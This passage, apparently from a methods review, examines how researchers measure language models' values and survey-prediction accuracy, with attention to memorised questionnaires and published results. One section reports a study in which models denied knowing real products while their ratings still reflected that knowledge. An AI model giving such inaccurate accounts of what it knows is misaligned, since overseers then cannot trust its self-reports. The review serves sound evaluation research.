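They therefore used people's answers to decide which values each response expressed. They recruited 681 people, and about 46 rated each response. Raters answered "How similar is this response to your own thoughts?" using the PVQ's six answer options, then filled in the PVQ-21 at the end. A response counts for a value if its ratings have a statistically significant rank correlation of at least 0.30 with the raters' scores for that value.

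Some of the results are intuitive. A student asked Dear Abby whether to stay friends with a girl who uses drugs, and one response advised bringing in a trusted adult. People who liked this response tended to score high on conformity (correlation 0.53) and low on self-direction (−0.36). Other results are puzzling. One response to the lonely user recommended getting back in touch with family, old friends or colleagues. It correlates negatively with benevolence (−0.34), the value most readers would probably assign it to, and counts for achievement (0.49) and power (0.37) instead.

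A surprising result like this could show something real about who likes such advice, or it could be an accident of which 46 people rated it. The researchers favor the first explanation. They argue that labels based on what a text seems to express reflect the stereotypes of whoever assigns them. They tested 20 items from each of two older datasets labeled this way, ValueNet and FULCRA, and only one ValueNet item and two FULCRA items correlated with the labeled value.

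This pilot is weaker evidence than it looks. With 40 people per item, it would miss most modest correlations. Nine of the ValueNet items and 11 of the FULCRA items correlated with at least one value. But each item was tested against ten values, and with a 5 percent false-positive rate per test, about eight items in 20 would correlate with at least one by chance.

### How many of the labels are luck

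The same arithmetic applies to the main study, where 520 responses and ten values give 5,200 correlations. If people's values had nothing to do with their ratings, about 4.3 percent of correlations based on 46 raters, or about 220, would still be above 0.30 or below -0.30. The study found 549, so some clearly reflect a real relationship, but up to two in five could be due to chance.

The rule also misses real associations. *Value Portrait* says 46 raters are enough to detect a correlation of 0.30 with 80 percent power, meaning four times out of five. The standard calculation requires about 85. With 46 raters, a response whose true correlation is exactly 0.30 exceeds the threshold only about half the time.

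As a check, the researchers looked at responses that correlated with more than one value. Values that correlated with a response in the same direction were on average 1.59 steps apart on Schwartz's circle, and values that correlated in opposite directions were 3.54 steps apart. This fits the theory, but chance correlations would show a similar pattern. People who score high on power also tend to score high on achievement and low on universalism, so a response that correlates with one of these scores by chance will tend to correlate with the others too.

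*Value Portrait* also reports high internal consistency for the models' ratings. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely answers to a set of items rise and fall together, ranges from 0.76 for tradition to 0.96 for power. This can't replace evidence from people, because some models rate nearly everything high and others rate nearly everything low, which is enough to make all the items rise and fall together across models. Unless the researchers removed these differences first, alpha would be high even for items that measure nothing in common.

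A better check is to assign the values using one group of people and test them on another. Song and colleagues did this with 559 of the original raters. They divided the raters into five groups, used four groups to determine which values each response counts for, and tested whether these values predicted the ratings in the fifth. People preferred responses that matched their own PVQ-21 profiles, a result very unlikely to be chance (p = 0.001). But the effect is small, with a partial correlation of 0.06. A person's value profile therefore explains less than half a percent of the variation that remains after allowing for how popular each response is and how each person rates the answers to a given query.

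The pattern is easier to see in averages. When Song and colleagues averaged the ratings of people who had no part in choosing the labels, the values explained 8.4 percent of the differences between items, compared with 2.3 percent expected by chance. The new items therefore carry information about people's values, though we can learn very little about a person from a single response. The corresponding result for personality traits was not significant.

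### Two profiles of the same models

When Song and colleagues compared eight open models' PVQ answers with the probabilities of possible replies to users, the replies were these 520 responses. The models neither wrote nor rated them. A value's score is based on the logarithms of the probabilities:

score(value) = average over queries of [average log P(response | query)]

The inner average covers only the query's responses that count for the value. Suppose one query has two power responses with log probabilities of −180 and −200, and another has one with −150. The query averages are −190 and −150, so the model's power score is −170. A score closer to zero means the model is more likely to give such responses.

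The ranking of the ten values by these scores agreed poorly with the PVQ-40 ranking. The average rank correlation was 0.31, compared with 0.74 between the PVQ-40 and the shorter PVQ-21. The correlation varied widely between models, and was 0.72 for Qwen 2.5 72B but −0.08 for Qwen 3 30B. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the new responses agreed with the PVQ-40 (0.45) about as well as the PVQ-21 did (0.46).

The 0.74 is a demanding standard, because the two PVQ versions share their format and much of their content. The 0.31 depends on how one handles response length. Every extra token lowers the total log probability. If each token contributes −4, a response of 40 tokens gets −160 and one of 50 gets −200. That difference is nearly as large as the gap between Qwen 2.5 72B's highest value, benevolence (−161.8), and its lowest, hedonism (−204.9). A value could therefore rank high because its responses are short.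 When Song and colleagues used the average per token instead of the total, the correlation with the PVQ-40 fell from 0.31 to −0.04, and with the PVQ-21 from 0.28 to −0.16.

Either way, the agreement is much lower than it is between the two questionnaires. But it's unclear whether the two kinds of profile are weakly related or unrelated. Quoting 0.31 without the other figure makes the result look more settled than it is.

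The fixed responses may also be unlike anything the model would write. To check, the researchers sampled ten of each model's own replies to every query and ranked them by probability together with the five fixed ones. Across all models, the most probable fixed response had a median rank of 4 out of 15. For the two Gemma models the median was 11, so all ten of the model's own replies were usually more probable than any fixed one. The scores for these models therefore compare responses they would be unlikely to give.

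Telling the models to answer as a member of a particular group widened the gap. Song and colleagues used eight groups, defined by sex, age, politics or education, and compared the changes in the models' profiles with real group differences in the European Social Survey. The average cosine similarity between the two was 0.60 on the PVQ-40 and −0.03 on the new responses. A model could produce this contrast if it had learned published results about older or left-wing people, since there are no published group results for the new responses. It could also do so if it had learned common beliefs about these groups but could apply them only when an item makes clear which value it is about.

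### What else changed along with the wording

It would be tempting to treat the difference between 0.74 and 0.31 as the effect of familiarity. But the PVQ and the new items differ in several other ways:

| | PVQ-40 | New responses |
|---|---|---|
| What the model sees | A short portrait of a person | A user's question or problem |
| How the researchers score it | Rating from 1 to 6 | Probability of a fixed response |
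| Average F1 for construct recognition | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| Text already on the web | Items, scoring key and results | Queries for years, complete set since 2025 |

Construct recognition was much lower on the new items. On the same kind of yes-or-no test that Song and colleagues used for their rewritten portraits, seven of the models scored 0.05 to 0.11. A model that said yes to every pairing would score 0.18 on the PVQ and, if asked about all 520 responses, about 0.12 on the new set, so the models recognized essentially nothing in the new items. This is unsurprising, given that advice to call old friends counts toward achievement. Low recognition is useful if the responses express values subtly, but it could also mean that many of the labels were accidents.

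Both papers tested Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 2.5 7B, which makes it possible to look at scoring separately. *Value Portrait* had its models rate the responses on the six-point scale, as people had. The published scores give these rank correlations:

| Model | PVQ-40 and ratings of new responses | PVQ-40 and probabilities of new responses | Ratings and probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | −0.06 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
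| Gemma 3 27B | 0.44 | 0.26 | −0.09 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

The results from the new responses still don't match those from the PVQ when the models give ratings, so the use of probabilities is probably not the whole reason for the gap. The last column shows that the scoring method also matters. Gemma 3 27B's ranking of the values differs considerably between ratings and probabilities, even though the responses are identical. These are three fairly small models from separate experiments, and a correlation over ten values is imprecise. Gemma 3 4B's ratings in particular hardly differ between values, so their order means little.

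The new items are only partly new. Their queries come from Reddit posts, advice columns and shared chatbot conversations, which are common in training data, so a model may have seen a query together with the replies that people or ChatGPT gave at the time. The five responses were new when the researchers wrote them. The researchers tested Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 by April 2025, shortly before publication, so those models can't have learned the finished set. Models trained since then may have learned it, because the responses and their correlations are freely available.

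Testing the effect of familiarity would require new items that differ from the PVQ's only in being unfamiliar. They would be short portraits with the same answer scale, measure constructs as easy to recognize as those in the originals, and be validated on people. The portrait about colleagues who check before they decide is an attempt at such an item, though its construct is less obvious than those of most PVQ portraits. If models answered the new items differently from the familiar ones and people did not, familiarity would be the most likely reason.

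### People don't match their own questionnaires either

Even a respondent with no memory of the PVQ may express one set of values on a questionnaire and another in concrete decisions. *Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) measured this in both people and models. Its dataset, VALACT-15K, uses 3,000 posts in which Reddit users ask for advice about work, money, education, relationships or ethics. For each post, GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 each wrote ten actions, one for each of Schwartz's values. The researchers arranged the 20 actions into five questions with four options each, for a total of 15,000 questions.

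The researchers gave the PVQ-40 and about 110 of these questions to 55 Americans, and kept the 47 who passed enough attention checks. Ten models also answered both sets. For each value, they compared its PVQ-40 score with how often respondents chose actions associated with it. The correlation was 0.41 for people and 0.32 for models.

The human figure suggests that most of the disagreement comes from the difference between describing oneself and choosing an action. The models' 0.32 alone might have looked like a sign that they answer the PVQ from memory. The remaining difference of 0.09 is negligible because each correlation rests on only ten values. Treating the values as independent gives a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly −0.3 to 0.8 for people.

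The comparison has other weaknesses. Two of the five PVQ prompts named Schwartz's theory or the questionnaire itself, so the models didn't need to recognize it. People completed the PVQ before the new questions, which could have made them try to be consistent. When the researchers repeated five questions within a session, people chose the same option only 69 percent of the time, and such inconsistency limits how high any correlation can be.

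People's choices may also depend on how practical each option is, as well as on the value it represents. In one post, a mother is upset that her three-year-old's father is taking him to his new partner's house to play on a bouncy castle. One option is to propose a meeting about their co-parenting agreement, and another is to remind the father of family traditions and how the event might affect them. Even a person devoted to tradition may find the second suggestion odd. If the option representing tradition is often the least practical one, everyone will seem to care little about tradition.

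This may be why the ten models' choices correlated with each other at 0.99 or above, and with the average human choices at 0.99. Huang and colleagues see the correlation between models as evidence that training has given them nearly the same values, but agreement about which advice is sensible would also produce this correlation.

Two experts checked the actions by trying to find the one that represented a given value, and succeeded 91.3 percent of the time. This shows that the value is visible in the text, but not that people who hold the value choose the action, the test that 71 of the 80 responses written for particular values had failed. The correlation of 0.41 doesn't show this either, because it compares averages for ten different values. Validation requires a separate correlation for each value across the 47 people, to see, for example, whether those with higher PVQ scores for tradition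 choose its actions more often.

When told which value to look for, four models chose the right action in VALACT-15K 88.7 percent of the time, where guessing would give 25 percent, so its constructs are easy to recognize. The constructs in the 520 responses are nearly impossible to recognize, yet both sets agree with the PVQ about equally, at 0.32 for VALACT-15K and 0.31 for the responses. If hidden constructs were the main reason for low agreement, VALACT-15K should have agreed with the PVQ more. This comparison only hints that the main reason lies elsewhere, because the two studies used different models and methods. Neither set is free of contamination, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that models may have seen the Reddit posts in training.

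### New dilemmas beside famous ones

Published and newly written items differ more in familiarity for moral dilemmas than for value portraits. In the best-known dilemma, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. Philosophers and psychologists have discussed it for decades. The web contains the story, the usual verdict and the arguments for and against, so a model can repeat that verdict without working through the dilemma.

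A new dilemma meant for comparison with a familiar one has to keep the features that affect people's judgments. Suppose an engineer can open a floodgate so that the water drowns one farmer instead of five campers. As in the trolley problem, one person dies instead of five, and the death is a side effect of redirecting a threat. But readers may doubt that the campers would drown, or think that the farmer has a right to be safe on his own land. Either difference could change a model's verdict for good reasons.

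The human comparison works as it does for portraits, except that many people also know the trolley problem. Researchers should therefore ask participants whether they have seen it before, and compare the models with those who haven't. Suppose 80 percent of these people approve of diverting the trolley and 65 percent approve of opening the floodgate, while a model approves in 95 percent of its answers to the first and 70 percent of its answers to the second. The model's approval falls by 25 points, 10 more than the people's. Those 10 points could come from the model's familiarity with the trolley problem, or from its being more sensitive to some detail of the new story. Researchers could tell these two explanations apart by writing several new dilemmas for each famous one, because the details would vary while the difference in familiarity stayed the same.

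A new dilemma of this kind should get the same answers as the original. Changing one word in a published scenario, as Schröder and colleagues did, is therefore not a substitute for writing a new one, because they meant their altered scenarios to get different answers.

### Keeping a set of items new

After authors publish new items, later models may train on them. One remedy is to keep producing fresh items, for example from questions that people posted after the latest training cutoff. Language models can write the responses cheaply, but people still have to rate each batch. At £9 an hour and an expected 20 minutes each, the 681 raters of *Value Portrait* would have cost about £2,000 before platform fees. That is affordable once, but harder to justify for every new generation of models.

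Song and colleagues mention simulated respondents as a complementary way to validate items on a larger scale. Here that would be circular, because the simulated respondents are themselves language models and may have learned the PVQ and its scoring key. A new item could then correlate with the PVQ because the model associates both with power, even if people who want power would not agree with the item. Simulation might help discard bad items early, but the final check has to use people.

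Validating a large pool of items once and using it up gradually is more economical. A researcher with 400 validated items could publish 100, with everyone's answers, and use another 100 in each of the next three years. Other researchers can't examine the withheld items, but publishing the human correlations for every item would help, as would letting an independent group inspect the withheld ones. Sending a withheld item to a commercial model also discloses it to the company that runs the model, which may keep the text. Researchers can avoid this with open models by running them on their own machines.

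A random split also helps show whether publishing items changes models' answers. Because the split is random, any model trained before publication should score similarly on the published and withheld items. Suppose such models average 3.0 on the published power items and 3.1 on the withheld ones, while models trained afterwards average 2.2 on the published items and 3.0 on the withheld ones. Newer models may differ from older ones in many ways, but most of these differences would affect both halves alike, so a large drop only in the published half would be good evidence that the published text had changed the answers.

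## National surveys whose results have been published

A model may still draw on a survey's published results when a question is paraphrased. This is a particular problem with the WVS and other national surveys, because researchers often tell a model to answer as a citizen of some country and then compare its answers with that country's averages. Suppose a model answering as a Kenyan gives 8 on a ten-point scale, and the Kenyan average is also 8. The model may have learned the average from a table, inferred it from other text about Kenya, or started from a partly remembered figure and adjusted it. In all three cases, it would probably still answer 8 if the question were paraphrased.

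*WorldValuesBench* (2024), a dataset built from the World Values Survey, reports that the survey's seventh wave, from 2017 to 2022, asked 94,728 people in 64 countries and territories 290 questions. The answers are public, in a file with one row per person and one column per question. A model would learn little from the file itself, since it would have to count answer codes across thousands of rows to get a percentage. But reports, journal articles and news stories print the percentages. The same is true of the American National Election Studies (ANES) and the Cooperative Election Study (CES), two large surveys of American voters.

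Some prompts are worded almost like requests for a survey's published results. *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models* (2024) instructed the model to respond "as if you are answering the World Values Survey for a citizen of" a named country. Researchers can check for this problem by running the same prompt without the survey's name. If the answers then move away from the published averages, the name was probably helping the model recall memorized data.

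Researchers have four main ways to check for recall of results, listed here from weakest to strongest:

| Check | What it can exclude | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the model for the published figures | Very little, though a success is evidence of recall | Use of figures that the model can't or won't recite |
| Compare surveys published before and after the training cutoff | Recall of the later results | Reuse of earlier results for the same questions |
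| Use questions never asked before, in a survey published after the cutoff | Reuse of earlier results for the same questions | Prompts and methods chosen after the researchers saw the answers |
| Register predictions for such questions before anyone has answered | Recall of the answers, and methods chosen to fit them | Generalization from results on related questions |

### Asking for the figures

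No one appears to have published a test of whether models can recite WVS or ANES percentages. The Lithuanian recall test asked only for the wording of questions. *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (Doudkin, 2026) comes closest, using questions from the CES, the Eurobarometer and two British surveys. The models declined literal requests for the tables. Doudkin, who works at an AI company, doesn't treat this as evidence that they hadn't learned the results, because a model may retrieve a figure and adjust it without being able to quote its source.

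When a model does give a figure, the researcher needs to know how often an informed guess would come as close. *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026) describes a similar test for published experiments. Researchers give the model the reference and the claim but not the data, and flag any answer within 0.05 standard deviations of the published effect. For survey percentages, one might count answers within one point of the published figure. If informed guesses fall evenly within ten points on either side, one in ten will pass by luck. A model that passed on six questions in ten would almost certainly have memorized some of the figures.

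Researchers can also ask models for results that nobody has published. Doudkin calculated CES results on life events, such as visiting an emergency room, for three groups that each combined four demographic characteristics. Neither simulating a panel of respondents nor asking the models directly for the percentages was more accurate than using the real national figures, which differed from the groups' results by 7.00 points on average. This would be expected if the models depended on published figures, but small groups are also harder for anyone to predict, and there were only three of them.

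On published national results, the direct request was off by 6.27 points on average, compared with 12.39 for panels in which each simulated person picked their own answers. It was closer in all nine comparisons. A model can therefore match a country's results without simulating any of its citizens, so a good match is poor evidence that the simulated citizens are realistic.

Powdthavee and Geiger (2026), in *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action*, tried to separate memory from inference by giving models the wrong country names. One question in a 2021/22 survey of 125 countries asked people what share of their compatriots would give 1 percent of their income to fight climate change. When models were given only a country's name, their average error in estimating the answers ranged from 7.56 points (Claude 3.5 Haiku) to 13.0 points (Gemini 2.5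 Flash). A fuller prompt also contained data about the country, including how willing its people were to contribute themselves. Swapping the names while keeping the data changed the average error by less than a point, and Powdthavee and Geiger conclude that the models reasoned from the data rather than retrieving stored values.

That conclusion applies to prompts that contain useful data. Studies of national values often give a model little more than the country's name, so it has to rely on the name. The result for Claude, the most accurate of the four models, is also ambiguous. When the researchers reversed the willingness figures but left the names alone, Claude's error rose by only 0.80 points, which was not statistically significant. Claude stayed about as accurate when either the names or the figures were wrong, so the test doesn't establish which it normally relied on.

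### Before and after the cutoff

The dates alone often prevent researchers from ruling out recall. In *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026) used GPT-4o mini to estimate the distribution of answers to 84 policy questions from the 2022 CES for each of 20 groups defined by race, gender and ideology. One method had the model answer each question 20 times as a member of the group, and the other asked it for the percentages directly. The direct method came closer to the human distribution in 77.3 percent of the 1,680 combinations of question and group.

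The CES data came out in March 2023, before the model's training cutoff of October 2023. Gong and colleagues think it unlikely that the training data contained results broken down by these groups, but they acknowledge that it may have included documents with summary statistics. A model that had learned some CES percentages could use them more easily when asked for percentages than when playing one person, so part of the direct method's advantage in their main comparison might be recall. They plan to repeat the study with the 2024 survey, released in April 2025. A smaller advantage on the newer results would support this explanation.

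Whether a survey's results could be in a model's training data depends on when they were published, not when people gave their answers. *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?* (2026) tests a version of GPT-4 with a cutoff of April 2023 against the 2021 wave of a long-running American household survey, which was released in October 2024. The training data could have included a great deal about life in 2021, but not these results. Using recent survey waves does not by itself rule out contamination. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) uses the 2016 to 2024 waves of the US General Social Survey partly because they "partially mitigate" contamination, but most of those waves were public before the cutoffs of current models.

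A before-and-after comparison also needs surveys of similar difficulty. *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) compares WVS data from 2020 with American and German surveys released in 2025. The models predicted all of them about equally well, so the researchers infer that the WVS data had not leaked. But the surveys contain different questions. If the WVS questions were harder to predict, recall could have raised the models' accuracy on them to the same level. The Qwen models tested could also have been trained on the German data, because their cutoffs are unknown and the paper lists the data as appearing more than three months before their release.

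A yearly survey avoids some of these problems. In *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts*, Giarimpampa, Meier and colleagues (2026) had seven models predict the results of eight annual surveys of computer-security staff between 2017 and 2025. They included GPT-3.5 because its 2021 cutoff falls in the middle of the series. The models' predictions fitted the real results poorly in every year, and no worse after the cutoffs, so there was no sign that the models had memorized the reports. This is fairly good evidence about these surveys but weak evidence about the WVS, since far more people write about national values than about the staffing of security centers.

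### Why an old question makes a weak test

A later wave may be a weak test even if it was conducted after the model's training cutoff. Opinions on most subjects change slowly, so a model that has memorized the last wave's results can predict the next wave's without any information about what happened in between.

The Baltimore Area Survey, an annual survey of Baltimore and the surrounding county, shows how slowly average answers can change. Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, ranked 44 questions that appeared in both 2025 and 2026 by their average answers, and the two rankings correlated at 0.98. They also had GPT-4.1 play the 2025 respondents and answer six repeated questions about transport problems. The prompt included each person's earlier answers, and the model copied them every time. The resulting averages were within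 0.03 of the real 2026 averages on a scale from 0 to 1, so someone who saw only the averages could mistake the copying for accurate forecasting.

The WVS has the same weakness over a longer interval. In *Matching-LLM*, Jiang, Wei and Zhang (2026) paired each American and Chinese respondent in the seventh wave with a demographically similar person from the sixth, and used the earlier respondent's answers as predictions. They compared these predictions with GPT-4o's answers and with a weighted mix of the two. On six questions about family and gender roles that they had not used to set the weights, the mix came closer to the real averages than GPT-4o alone in 11 of 12 comparisons. In China, the sixth-wave answers alone beat the mix on all six questions. A model that had memorized the sixth wave could therefore appear to capture public opinion at the time of the seventh.

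*Out of One, Many* (2022) compares GPT-3's predictions of presidential votes with the ANES for 2012, 2016 and 2020. GPT-3's training data ended in 2019, so the model can't have learned the 2020 results. But most Americans vote for the same party from one election to the next, so learning who voted for whom in 2016 would have helped it considerably in predicting the 2020 votes.

A better approach is to compare the model's error with the error from repeating the last published figure. Say that 60 percent of a country agreed with a statement in the last wave, 54 percent agree in the new one, and the model predicts 58. The model is off by 4 points and the old figure by 6. If the model is more accurate than the old figures across many questions, and especially on those where opinion has moved a lot, it must be using something other than the old table, though that could be another organization's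 poll on the same question. If it is only as accurate as the old figures, its accuracy is not evidence of anything beyond memory.

Models do worse on questions that pollsters have rarely asked. Morris, Leff and Enns, in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, report that a system called THESEUS came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of President Trump and within 1.8 points on which party people would vote for in Congress, but was off by as much as 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. They published this through Verasight, which sells surveys of real people and so has an interest in the result. Recall of old polls would produce this pattern, but it could also arise because people write far more about Trump than about minor issues, which gives a model more to generalize from.

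### Predictions made before anyone answered

Bafna and colleagues at least partly avoided using old questions and answers. They had GPT-4.1 predict the answers to 22 questions in the 2026 Baltimore survey that were not in the 2025 survey. They did this after the questionnaire was final but before any resident had received it, so the model can't have memorized the answers. They registered the predictions, the tests and the thresholds for success on July 8, 2026.

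The model played each of the 1,271 people who had taken part in 2025. Each prompt contained one person's demographic profile and answers to 258 questions from that year, followed by the new questions. The researchers then calculated, for each question, the average answer, the variance, and the difference between pairs of groups, such as city and county residents. To compare questions with different scales, they converted the averages to a scale from 0 to 1:

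normalized mean = (mean − 1) / (number of scale points − 1)

The predicted average for residents' satisfaction with local businesses was 3.2 on a five-point scale, which converts to 2.2/4, or 0.55, on a scale from 0 to 1. The 1,161 people who answered in 2026 also averaged 0.55.

The study examined whether simulation can help survey designers choose between candidate questions, for example by identifying those that nearly everyone will answer the same way. How the questions rank matters more for this purpose than the exact figures, so the researchers tested rank correlations. They also split the human respondents at random into two halves and correlated the halves, which gives an idea of how high a correlation the data allow.

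| Ranking of the 22 questions by | Model and people | Two halves of the people | Passed the registered test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer | 0.71 | 0.98 | Yes |
| Variance | 0.31 | 0.92 | No |
| Difference, city and county | 0.88 | 0.88 | Yes |
| Difference, Black and White | 0.68 | 0.87 | Yes |
| Difference, conservative and liberal | 0.08 | 0.35 | No |
| Difference, full-time employed and unemployed | 0.57 | 0.55 | Yes |

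The model did about as well as the human data allow on the differences between city and county and between employed and unemployed people. Its failure on ideology is harder to interpret, because conservatives and liberals in Baltimore hardly differed on these questions and even the two halves of the human sample agreed only weakly.

Of the 22 questions, nine had never appeared in the survey in any form, three had appeared with a different answer scale, and ten had been in the 2024 survey. The model might have known the 2024 results for those ten. When the researchers left them out, the correlation for average answers rose from 0.71 to 0.80, and the correlations for city and county and for employment also rose. The correlation for race fell to 0.58 and no longer met the threshold. Memory of the 2024 survey therefore doesn't explain the main result, though 12 questions are a small sample. Even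 with all 22, the 95 percent interval for the 0.71 correlation runs from 0.34 to 0.90.

The new answers were hard to predict from the 258 old ones in the prompt without a language model. Two simple statistical methods using the 2025 answers reached only 0.22 and 0.19, so GPT-4.1 added information beyond what these methods captured. It may have drawn on published surveys about similar questions elsewhere, which registration can't prevent.

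Registration also makes mistakes visible. The code behind the registered predictions had discarded some valid answers to four questions. The researchers corrected the error using the stored answers and none of the 2026 data, and they report both versions. The correlation for average answers is 0.71 with the correction and 0.62 without it. Without the correction, the employment result also drops to 0.43 and fails its test.

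Jiang and colleagues also predicted the 2024 US presidential election by mixing GPT-4o's simulated votes with the results of the two previous elections. Their best estimate for the weight of the old results was 0.90, with an interval from 0.82 to 0.97. They used the lower end, 0.82, and predicted 310 electoral votes for the Republican candidate, who won 312. They ran the simulations before the election but did not register their analysis in advance, so readers can't tell whether they chose 0.82 before or after they knew the result.

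Bafna and colleagues warn that means, variances and the sizes of group differences still have to come from people. Their method's predicted answers were too uniform, with an average variance of 0.06 compared with 0.10 for people, and the full distributions differed significantly on 20 of the 22 questions. GPT-4.1 predicted that 85 percent of residents would say they walked somewhere a few times a week, but only 16 percent gave that answer. It also often got the sizes of group differences wrong. For example, it predicted that employed and unemployed people would differ by 0.95 standard deviations in their satisfaction with local businesses, but the real difference was 0.06.

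For research on values, the study is mainly useful as an example of how to run a test. Most of its questions concerned transport, housing, windows and shops, and the model ranked questions about attitudes less well (0.63) than questions about behavior and experience (0.85). A similar study could register a model's predictions for every new question in the next wave of the WVS, country by country. It should probably not give the model individual respondents' earlier answers, since most studies of national values don't.

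### Telling a model not to know

Telling the model to ignore what it has learned would be much simpler. For example, a prompt could describe a Kenyan farmer who has never seen a survey report. *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such instructions work, using products and organizations instead of survey results.

They collected real but obscure names in six domains: dietary supplements, skincare, food additives, household chemicals, brands and civic organizations. For each one they invented a similar-looking name, such as "Psyllyer humb" for psyllium husk, a fiber supplement. They discarded 697 of the 1,158 invented names because at least one of the tested models claimed to recognize them. This left 178 pairs. The documented facts about the real item were favorable in 88 pairs and unfavorable in 90.

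Five models, all versions of Gemini 3.5 Flash or GPT-5.6 accessed through the companies' services, then rated the real and invented items from 1 to 7. The study collected 145,560 ratings, some from simulated experts or with no persona. The main result comes from the 32,760 ratings in which the prompt described a person who knew little about the subject and had never heard of the item.

The models rated favorable real items 0.324 points higher than their twins on average, with a 95 percent interval from 0.243 to 0.407, although the ratings should have been equal if the instruction had worked. The gap was positive at all five endpoints, ranging from 0.188 to 0.407. Yet when the researchers asked two of the models, in the same role, whether they knew a real item, neither model said yes to any of its 96 questions. A model's denial is therefore weak evidence that its knowledge has no influence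 on its answers, which is also a reason to give little weight to the refusals that Doudkin recorded.

For unfavorable items, the average gap was only 0.077 points, and its interval included zero. This average combines two opposite results. The models rated the real items 0.359 points lower than the twins for household chemicals and food additives, where the rating question was fairly directly about the known hazard, but 0.438 points higher for brands and civic organizations.

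Lee and colleagues suggest that two influences are at work. A real name may seem familiar, which raises the rating whatever the facts are, while knowledge of the facts raises the rating of good items and lowers that of bad ones. If each influence is equally strong for good and bad items, one can separate them:

familiarity = (gap for favorable items + gap for unfavorable items) / 2

knowledge of the facts = (gap for favorable items − gap for unfavorable items) / 2

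For household chemicals, the gaps are 0.285 and −0.565. This gives −0.140 for familiarity and 0.425 for the facts, so the models' ratings mostly followed the facts about the hazards. For brands, the gaps are 0.505 and 0.631, which gives 0.568 for familiarity and −0.063 for the facts. The models apparently rated real companies above nonexistent ones, even if the real company had a bad record. The researchers grouped the domains only after seeing the overall average, so this breakdown is exploratory.

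The twins are not perfect controls. With no persona in the prompt, twins of favorable items were rated 0.791 points higher than twins of unfavorable ones, although all the twins were invented, so the names themselves must carry hints about whether something is good or bad. A person who had never heard of psyllium husk might also prefer it to Psyllyer humb, because "husk" is a word and "humb" isn't. Lee and colleagues didn't test any people, so part of the gap may be a reasonable reaction to the names rather than leaked knowledge.

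How far this applies to values is uncertain. Most WVS questions ask about things everyone knows, such as family or religion, so they contain no obscure item for a persona to be ignorant of. The WVS questions about confidence in organizations are the closest match. In the study's civic organizations domain, the gap was only 0.052 points for favorable items and 0.244 for unfavorable ones. The result is still a good reason not to rely on an instruction such as "answer without using survey results", even if the model agrees to follow it.

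The twin method could be adapted to surveys by pairing an old question about Kenya with a new one. The model would know just as much about the country but have no result to recall for the new question. An invented country would be a bad twin for Kenya because it would lack a history and a culture as well as published results, and the gap in the model's accuracy would reflect all of these differences. Researchers would need to ask Kenyans the new question and measure how predictable each question is, for example by collecting estimates from people who know Kenya well but haven't seen the survey. If these people were off by about 8 points on both questions, while the model was off by 3 on the old one and 8 on the new one, the model had probably learned the published result.

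## Comparing answers to familiar and new items

Rewording experiments and new items each provide part of the answer. A researcher can combine them by giving familiar, paraphrased, cue-reduced and new items to both a model and a sample of people. Researchers have done each part separately, but no one appears to have published a combined study of a value questionnaire.

### One answer format for all four versions

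The researcher starts with the familiar items for a value, writes a paraphrase and a cue-reduced version of each, and adds new items already validated on people. Every item should use the PVQ's format, a short portrait rated from 1 to 6, where 6 is most important, so that a difference in format can't explain a difference in the answers.

No person should see two versions of the same portrait, because anyone who notices the repetition may repeat their earlier answer. The survey therefore has three forms. On the first, a third of the portraits have their published wording, a third are paraphrases and a third are cue-reduced. The other two forms rotate the versions, so that each version of each portrait reaches a third of the people. Everyone answers the new items. The model gets each item in a separate session, so it can't carry an answer between versions.

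### An invented example

Suppose the value is benevolence, which means caring for the people close to one. The scores in this table are invented.

| | Familiar | Paraphrase | Cue-reduced | New |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 5.4 | 5.3 | 4.9 | 4.6 |
| People | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.2 |
| Model's drop from familiar items | | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| People's drop from familiar items | | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
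| Model's drop minus people's drop | | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

The model scores 0.8 points lower on the new items than on the familiar ones. But people score 0.3 points lower too, and few of them know the PVQ, so the new items are probably a little harder to agree with. Subtracting the human drop from the model's leaves 0.5 points that the change in meaning doesn't explain.

The bottom row also suggests where the 0.5 comes from. Replacing the published wording with a paraphrase accounts for 0.1. Making the construct harder to recognize adds 0.3, bringing the total to 0.4. The remaining 0.1 is the difference between the cue-reduced items and the new ones. It could arise, for example, if a model still recognizes a familiar portrait from its content after a thorough rewrite.

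This reading depends on two assumptions. First, the paraphrases must leave the construct as obvious as it was, or the 0.1 for wording will include some effect of recognition. Second, the construct must be about as hard to recognize in the new items as in the cue-reduced ones. If it were as obvious as in the original portraits, recognition would raise the model's score on the new items and partly hide the other effects. The researcher can check both assumptions by asking the model what each item measures.

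The comparison also works only if recognizing an item doesn't change people's answers. People probably don't remember the published wording, but they can recognize an item about kindness and may want to look kind. If so, part of their drop comes from recognition, and the 0.3 measures only how much more recognition affects the model than it affects people.

The most doubtful assumption is that a change in meaning moves a model's rating as far as it moves a person's. In the experiment by Schröder and colleagues, GPT-4o mini's ratings moved only about a fifth as far as people's. If the model in the example were equally insensitive, the new items' meaning would explain only about 0.06 of its drop instead of 0.3, leaving 0.74 unexplained. The model's score of 5.4 is also close to the top of the scale, so it has little room to rise. To estimate a model's sensitivity, the researcher can write stronger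 and weaker versions of some new items and compare how far the model's and people's ratings move.

A general reluctance to agree with unfamiliar items could produce the same drop. The researcher can test for this by measuring all ten values and centering the scores within each version, as GESIS recommends for people. If the model rates every value 0.5 points lower on new items, centering removes the drop and the value profile stays the same.

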